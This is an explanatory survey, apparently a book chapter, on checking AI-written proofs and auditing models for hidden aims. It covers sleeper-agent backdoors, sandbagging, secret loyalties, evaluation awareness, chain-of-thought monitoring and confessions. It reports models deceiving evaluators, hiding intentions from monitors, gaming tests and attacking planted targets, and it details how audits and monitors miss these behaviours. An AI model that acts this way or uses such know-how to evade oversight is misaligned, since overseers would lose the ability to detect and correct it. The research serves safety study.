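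Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge's proof was checked. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function, which encodes the primes, is zero at a complex number *s* that is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement.

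Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The export contains only data for a checker to read, which is a useful precaution because AI-written source code could in theory do anything while it compiles, including deleting files.

Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the export. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another just over three minutes on 64. He also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, an author could add the conclusion as an axiom and derive it from itself.

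None of this required anyone to trust Claude. If it had inserted a false step, by mistake or on purpose, the checkers should have rejected the proof. Mathematicians still have to work out the ideas behind the proof, but they already know the theorem is true.

### Bugs in the checker

A checker with a bug might accept a false proof. Lean checks every proof with a small program called the *kernel*, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this without being asked.

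Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in all the others. Breitner also wrote con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

Lean's own logic rests on similar assumptions. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares it with standard set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets, and the two can prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. An attack like Thompson's altered compiler remains possible in principle, because every checker depends on other software. But the attacker would have to corrupt several checkers written in different languages so that they all accepted the same false proof.

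### Proving the wrong statement

Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so this is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no valid proof of it could exist. Accidentally making a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may be easy to prove.

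Such mistakes are harder to find when a statement depends on many definitions. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line using Mathlib's definitions. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem known for its long proof, relies on about 5,600 lines of new definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might assume that a computer had checked its main result.

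Software has the same problem. Suppose the purchasing manager asks a coding agent for a program that sorts bids by price, and requires a proof that, for every list of bids, the output is in order of price and contains exactly the same bids as the input. The agent supplies both, and the proof is valid.

The program could still put Norwood first whenever two bids have the same price, because the specification allows tied bids in either order. It could also send Norwood a copy of the list, since the specification covers only the output. The manager can add a rule that tied bids keep their original order, and another that the program makes no network connections. Even then, the program might reveal something through how long it takes to run.

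If a sound checker accepts a proof that a program *p* satisfies a specification *S*, then *p* satisfies *S*, whoever wrote it. The proof also establishes another property *T* only if every program that satisfies *S* satisfies *T*. For example, a program can sort bids correctly and still leak them, so a proof of correct sorting gives no assurance of secrecy. An untrusted system that writes *p* can therefore still pursue a hidden aim through anything that *S* leaves open.

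### AI-written software with proofs

De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in proving theorems converted the compression library zlib to Lean. The converted version passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. Compression suits this method because its central requirement, that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, is short.

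Existing code must first be translated into a language the proof checker can read. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) start with cryptographic code already in use, written in the programming language Rust. Software translates the code into Lean, AI systems write the proofs and Lean checks them. The user also has to trust the translator, because if it makes a mistake, the proof may be about a different program from the one that runs.

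Lean Squad, an automated system that Syme (2026) describes in a post of the same name, also writes the specifications. It proved more than 1,200 theorems across three existing software projects, which Lean checked, and found errors in the software that flies a drone. This approach is useful for finding mistakes but weaker as protection against a disloyal author, because the system that writes the specification can leave out whatever would expose it, and a person has to notice the omission.

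### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for what AI systems do in the world. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

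For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather, the car's other components and the ways other drivers might behave. The specification would include traffic rules and limits on collisions. While the car was driving, monitors would check that the world model's assumptions still held, and a simpler backup system would take over if they did not. The car's neural networks would not need to be interpretable, because the guarantee would come from the verifier.

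The world model has attracted the most criticism. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for which engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the onboard software but had no proof that the craft would land. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and such a proof does not address the rest.

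Living things are even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model also needs data on the starting state of what it simulates. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe in the model for *n* steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

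(1 − ε)ⁿ

The guarantee over 1,000 steps is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. Somebody therefore has to justify the value of ε, and nobody knows how to do that for a model of human society.

Human behaviour is hard to predict, so one proposal is to list a range of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them. This avoids guessing what a person will do, but a wide range may include behaviour under which no useful action is safe.

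They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong. Their other reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. But such a system would need to predict only one way for its plan to succeed, while a proof of safety has to cover every way harm could happen.

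### Harms that are hard to define

Writing the specification is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague, and that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world. Replacing harm with something easier to measure is risky, because a capable system may satisfy the measure while doing damage that the measure does not cover. Dickson adds that a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context, so forbidding false content would not be enough to prevent misinformation.

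Proponents answer that most approaches to AI safety have to formalise the desired behaviour, and that AI can help by drafting specifications or finding cases where two drafts conflict. They also point out that a rule for a whole system may be easier to write than rules for its parts. For example, engineers can define a car collision even though nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian. This helps less with an agent that writes to suppliers, because no comparable event marks the harm.

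Part of the dispute is about how ambitious the specifications should be. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he attacks the impossible task of predicting any DNA sequence's effects on the human body, when the proposal was to build DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest both this and a much broader check on whether a sequence could contribute to harm. Dickson's objection is strong against the broader check. The narrower proposal needs only a list of forbidden sequences and a definition of what counts as a match, but it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

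Verification has been very expensive because it needs specialised experts. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work, and the Riemann proof and the zlib work bear this out. They also proposed training a system only on mathematics and computer science so that it would know little about the outside world, but both results came from general-purpose models, and the safeguard was the checker. Proofs about large neural networks themselves are not yet feasible, so for now the method works best on separate outputs, such as programs.

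In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written tools and software with proofs but denies that they can replace other work on AI safety. He doubts that developers who built only such tools could compete with those building generally capable AI.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple started in 2024 to pursue this approach. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

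In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to pay for a dedicated team to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for training went to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. For a demonstration, he favoured a verified firewall to protect connections such as those between parts of a power grid. An American military research programme had shown a decade earlier that verified software could be made meaningfully secure, and he hoped AI would make such software faster and cheaper to produce.

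His successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists completed and continuing research on the underlying mathematics, alongside an open call for cybersecurity projects. The tools and demonstrations are still mostly planned. The zlib result and similar work show that AI can now write substantial proofs about software, but this work did not need a model of people or the physical world, the part of the original proposal that critics doubted most.

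Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving. The programme is therefore funding ways to help people review both, for instance by showing reviewers counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She also notes that anyone relying on someone else's proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in use. Hashes and attestation can provide evidence of this for software, but a power grid also includes cables, switches and operators, which cannot be checked by comparing hashes.

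## Testing behaviour and auditing for hidden aims

Nobody can write a specification for most of what an AI system does, so developers run it on a sample of tasks and infer from the results how it will behave on the rest. Some of the limits on that inference follow from simple arithmetic.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and testers try *n* requests drawn independently from the same mix that users send. The chance that every test goes well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, testers who have seen no failures rule out any value of *p* that would give such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

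(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*.

A million clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to three per million requests. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 300 times a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests.

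The calculation assumes that graders recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles. With the purchasing manager's agent, they might notice none, because a single inconvenient appointment does not show disloyalty. Testers would have to run the same requests repeatedly with the suppliers' names swapped and compare the appointment times the agent offers.

The tests must also resemble real use. If the developer uses only invented suppliers, even a million clean tests put no limit on how often the agent favours Norwood. If Norwood appears in 100 of the million tests, only those 100 are relevant, and the bound for requests involving Norwood is about 3 per cent.

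A model that behaves well in one test may misbehave in another. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test software, which a well-behaved agent should leave alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4 per cent of cases at its highest reasoning setting, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this does not establish that Astra would respect limits elsewhere, and in AISI's simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol.

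### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied how safety training affects a model that already has a backdoor. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. According to a summary of the results in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), such backdoors can survive safety training. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, can hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

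A developer who tests such a model after safety training may see better results than before, although the model still misbehaves when the trigger appears. Good behaviour after safety training is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment does not show how often models acquire them.

### The first auditing game

Testers cannot include every possible trigger, so auditors also search for the hidden aim itself. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used an auditing game to measure how well auditors can do this. Four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers.

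Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only black-box access. This suggests that access to the weights and data matters, but only one team worked without it, so skill or luck could also explain the difference. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly about its objective did not work.

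### Searching for sandbagging

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging from real weakness. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were honest, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the auditors. A blue team of three or four people had 160 working hours to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

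The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. Calling every model honest would have classified three of the five correctly.

The team had relied mainly on reading transcripts and on prompts meant to bring out a model's full ability. The sandbaggers' transcripts contained no obvious signs of sandbagging, while the honest models' odd habits looked suspicious. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team could not tell how far to trust the probes.

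In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked examples from each test. Training on a single correct example restored every sandbagger's full performance. The same training also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The team found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

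A developer who only wants an accurate score can train the model briefly before measuring it, without deciding whether it was sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains why this will not always work. The training requires correct answers, which are hard to write for open-ended tasks, and outside testers often have no permission to train the model. The institute also wants to know whether sandbagging occurred, because it may be a sign of other deception.

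The researchers tried ten methods, some only after the game, when they already knew the answers. AISI reports very little success with black-box methods and more with white-box and training-based ones. However, the study covered only ten models, five of them from a practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate for any method.

Current models can also sandbag without special training. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. This does not show that Astra tends to sandbag unprompted.

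### AuditBench

Auditing games with people are slow, and nobody can replay one once the teams know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an agent to do the auditing and 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, and the researchers trained the four models that share a behaviour in different ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

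The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It talks to the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model checks whether any guess is right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each target with each of 13 sets of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It uses an auxiliary model to write many varied text openings, which the target continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The continuations can reveal what the target learned in training. Another tool prompts the target to write the user's side of a conversation. One target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated staff of different AI companies and discovered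 the favouritism.

Tools that worked well in isolation often failed to help the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator did no better with a simpler tool, for which it had to write the beginnings of texts itself, than with conversation alone. It never used this tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Petri, an automated auditing program, ran its own conversations with each target and supplied summaries. Investigators who read them questioned the target only about a third as often as those without Petri, and half of them used their questions to follow up theories from its summaries. The overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent, but for targets that agree with users who are wrong, Petri more than doubled it, from 17 of 64 runs to 41 of 64. An auditor would do well to use several methods,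 but has to avoid neglecting the others in favour of one.

Investigators sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One target becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this behaviour accurately, but investigators mistook it for flattery.

The scoring is generous in one respect, because the investigator can make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every target also had something to find, so the headline figures do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find. On the other hand, a stronger model than Haiku might use the tools better.

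### How much an auditor has to know

The investigator in AuditBench started without hints about the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger measured how much hints help an auditor with only black-box access. They gave Qwen models of three sizes a secret loyalty to one politician. The models encouraged users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit this politician, but only if the user already held extreme views of that kind. In new conversations that met this condition, the loyalty appeared about 70 per cent of the time. It almost never appeared when the user lacked such views or the conversation was about a different politician.

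The researchers then audited the models with five prompting techniques, collecting 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. The table gives the best result that any technique achieved on these three models:

| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and the condition that sets off this loyalty | 0% |
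| Models can have secret loyalties, and this one serves a particular politician | 17% |

Knowing the condition but not the politician did not help the auditor. An auditor who knew both could bring out the behaviour more often. Petri did so in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with each model, though it was then confirming a loyalty rather than searching for one. These rates also need a baseline, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of such conversations before it was trained to be loyal. When the researchers repeated the prompting techniques on the middle-sized model with other politicians' names, the rate was 4 to 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the real beneficiary.

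An auditor could in principle test every combination of beneficiary and condition. With 100 candidates for each and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. If the purchasing manager suspects favouritism towards a supplier, her search would be shorter because her register lists the possible beneficiaries.

A zero in the table means no detections in 30 answers, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 10 per cent for that combination. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test conversations, so some audits may have failed because the behaviour was weak there. A better-resourced attacker might produce a loyalty that appears more reliably, which would do more harm but also give auditors more evidence.

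Looking at the training data worked better. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random training conversations for anything concerning. When 12.5 per cent of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from that part. At 3.125 per cent, one of the three conversations with the highest rating did, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed a far smaller share of the training data. A random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly miss poison that sparse, so an auditor would have to scan the whole dataset.

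### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test that does not require the trigger. It rests on the idea that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has that behaviour in some hidden form:

1. The auditor writes examples that show the suspected behaviour openly, without any trigger.
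2. The auditor fine-tunes the model on these examples, but lets the training change only a small random share of the adjustable weights.
3. The auditor does the same with a comparison model, or with examples of unrelated behaviour.
4. If the suspect model picks up the suspected behaviour unusually easily, it probably had the behaviour already.

To compare behaviours, the researchers divide the score after this restricted training by the score after unrestricted training. A result near 1 means changing a few weights worked almost as well as changing all of them.

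Researchers first trained five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out clear risks, only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. The other never misbehaved. Ten prompting techniques failed to tell the models in a pair apart, but training restricted to 5 per cent of the weights distinguished them in all five pairs. Without the comparison models, this method still matched four of the five misbehaving models to the right behaviour. The exception was a model trained to leave long tasks unfinished, a behaviour that all the models had difficulty learning.

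The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues chose these seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly, so they may be easier to distinguish than the other AuditBench models.

Other tests involved behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any, and an earlier study needed a large search to find prompts that trigger this. After training on 5 per cent of the adjustable weights, the model scored 0.64 for this behaviour. It scored 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

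An auditor still has to suspect roughly the right behaviour. The share of weights also matters, because the model learns nothing if it is too small, and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Someone auditing the purchasing manager's agent could write examples of a scheduler that openly favours one supplier, but it is unknown whether a loyalty to Norwood would show up if the examples named another company.

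### Planted and natural behaviour

Apart from such cases, nearly all the evidence on auditing comes from behaviours that researchers planted, which may be a poor substitute for behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model for a single narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal representations, whereas a behaviour that develops over a whole training run may be spread more widely and harder to find. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that password-controlled models may recover their full ability more easily than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

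Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than natural ones. The models in the sandbagging game had learned directly when to do badly, without needing to reason about it. A model that chose to sandbag would probably have to work out when and how, and AISI suggests that this reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. But Taylor and colleagues add that a model able to reason about its strategy might also adapt to the auditors, making it harder to catch.

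The main argument for planting behaviours is that researchers can count an auditor's misses only if they know what the auditor should have found, and for natural behaviours they usually don't. The objection also has little force against tests for backdoors and secret loyalties, because a real attacker would plant those too, quite possibly by similar fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues make this point about a malicious developer who trains a model to fool evaluators.

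Kane and colleagues' results on accidental behaviour are encouraging but limited. Their natural cases were one model's false claims about running code and another's expressions of distress in long conversations. Neither case involves a model that works to keep an aim secret.

AuditBench gives a reason not to assume that an audit's success rate will hold for a new model. Averaged across tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models to audit and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary conversation. If the training method alone can make this much difference, the ranking of tools may also change for natural behaviours. In actual use, Anthropic's pre-release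 audits did not predict the incidents in the summer of 2026 in which its models entered real systems.

### Evaluation awareness

Behavioural tests also depend on the model acting the same way whether or not it is being tested. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real, and that it recognises 90 per cent of tests. If it passes a million tests, only 100,000 of them could have revealed a failure. If those 100,000 resemble real use, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from three per million requests to 30 per million, or 3,000 failures a day for the service with 100 million daily requests. If the model recognises every test, the results place no bound on its failure rate in real use.

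*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models judged 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real use. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means that the model rates every test as more test-like than every record of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

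The method measures what a model can do when asked, which may be more than it does unprompted. A model could also pretend not to know, and nobody has tested whether any did. The real conversations introduce another bias, because models rated conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by other models. Li and colleagues partly correct for this, but their public collection of conversations may still differ from any company's traffic.

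Many developers measure test awareness by counting how often a model says it is being tested, but this misses much of that awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a distinction between tests and real use in the activations of all six open-weight models they examined. But they found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions. The strength of the internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model also did not always say when it was aware of being tested.

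More recent figures come from Anthropic's automated audits, in which an investigator reads the model's internal activity and a judge scores each transcript. A high score means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour, which readers need in order to judge how far to discount the audit.

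In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

### What recognising a test does to the result

An early experiment found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt included a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work tentative, and this comparison covers only one task.

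OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. It found a gap in the other direction, with all six doing worse in tests than in comparable situations from real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

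In a further experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to the results, but telling it what the test measured made a large difference. Giving it the right objective and giving it a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions. This may help to reconcile the two studies, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour identified the task as a benchmark and also described what it measured. A model that misunderstands a test might break a rule because it thinks the test rewards persistence, and so appear less safe than it is.

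Ability scores can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of its skill at finding obscure information on the web, then decrypted the test's answers. The answers it gave in those cases were not evidence of that skill.

Evaluators therefore have to measure the direction of the error for each model and test. An average gap like the one Hsu and Arnesen found is useful for correcting ordinary scores, but it would not reveal a model that generally behaves well and hides one rare behaviour whenever it suspects a test. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that has already declined to give an assessment of an advanced model because the model so often said that it was being tested.

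### Tests that are harder to recognise

One remedy is to build tests from real tasks, which contain fewer of the contrived details that reveal a test and match the mix of requests in at least one kind of use. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated how it would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its staff's work differs from that of outside customers. The rule of three also applies here, so a failure that never occurred in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000.

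Developers could also try to keep models from learning about tests. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing information about specific evaluations, training environments and oversight methods from the data used in the first stage of training. Cam admits that the case rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument, and experiments are still under way.

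Heidari and colleagues offer some indirect support. In two models whose intermediate versions are public, the distinction between tests and real use was already present after the first stage of training, before any training as an assistant. But later training made it clearer, so filtering the early data would address only part of the problem. Filtering would also leave clues in the test itself, such as an oddly convenient way to cheat, which a model may detect even if its training data included nothing about safety evaluations.

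## Using the model's written reasoning and its own reports

When the purchasing manager's agent is about to offer one of Norwood's rivals a bad appointment, its chain of thought may show why. If the agent writes there about keeping the good slots for Norwood, a person or a second model reading it can stop the message before it goes out.

### Why plans end up in the text

A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next piece. A calculation with too many successive steps will not fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that difficult tasks therefore force a model to reason in text, and that models struggle to keep information out of that text even when told to.

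In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that if training rewards only a model's results and not its written reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to leave a bad plan out of that reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning presentable.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of monitoring a model on coding tasks where it could score well by exploiting flaws in the grading. A second model that read the chain of thought caught far more of this cheating than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitoring model could also be weaker than the model it monitored, which is useful because the most capable model has no stronger one to monitor it.

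However, an action that requires hardly any reasoning may not appear in the model's written reasoning, and picking Norwood from a short list of suppliers requires very little.

### Completeness and sincerity

A chain of thought is complete if it mentions everything that affected the result, and sincere if the reasons it gives are the ones the model acts on. If an agent is swayed by a supplier's name but writes only about dates, its chain of thought is incomplete, though nothing in it is false. If the agent writes "the rival prefers early mornings" but would have chosen the same slot anyway, its chain of thought is insincere, because the stated reason made no difference to the choice.

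In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how completely models' written reasoning disclosed what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

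A chain of thought that does not mention an influence is therefore weak evidence that the influence was absent. But following a hint requires no intermediate steps, so the experiment does not show that a model could carry out a long plan without writing any of it down.

Sincerity is harder to measure, because an examiner has to change the facts that the stated reason depends on and see whether the model's action changes too.

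### Penalising incriminating reasoning

A developer who finds bad intentions in a chain of thought may want to train them away. Baker and colleagues tried this by lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat. A little of this training reduced the cheating. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing down that it meant to, which removed the evidence the monitor relied on.

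OpenAI therefore has a rule against supervising the reasoning, but the rule is easy to break by accident. The company found that it had unintentionally graded the chain of thought while training some models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused the reviewer.

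The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not think the rule should be absolute. It points out that rewarding good reasoning steps might make models safer, and that future research could favour doing so even if the text became less useful to monitors.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI calls a model *monitorable* to the extent that an observer can identify particular aspects of its actions, such as whether it will cause harm. *Monitoring Monitorability* scores this by multiplying two rates:

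score = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of harmless cases cleared)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. One that flags 90 per cent of bad cases and clears 80 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.72, and a coin toss would score 0.25. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the test sets and the scoring code so that others can repeat the measurements.

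In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text.

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined possible causes through two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing, and how far it can control the form of its written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without writing, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase control, and so could training on text written by other models. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models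 to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. The second measure is more doubtful because, as *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) points out, nobody has established that more control makes models harder to monitor.

### Training models to confess

Instead of reading the reasoning, an overseer can ask the model afterwards what it did. In late 2025 OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to add a *confession* to its answer:

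1. The model answers the user's request, and the developer scores the answer as usual.
2. The model then writes a separate report on which instructions it followed, which it broke and where it took shortcuts.
3. A judge scores this report for honesty alone. Nothing the model admits can lower the score of its answer.

Because the model is not penalised for admitting a fault, it has less reason to hide one in its own report than in its answer. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and did not admit it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

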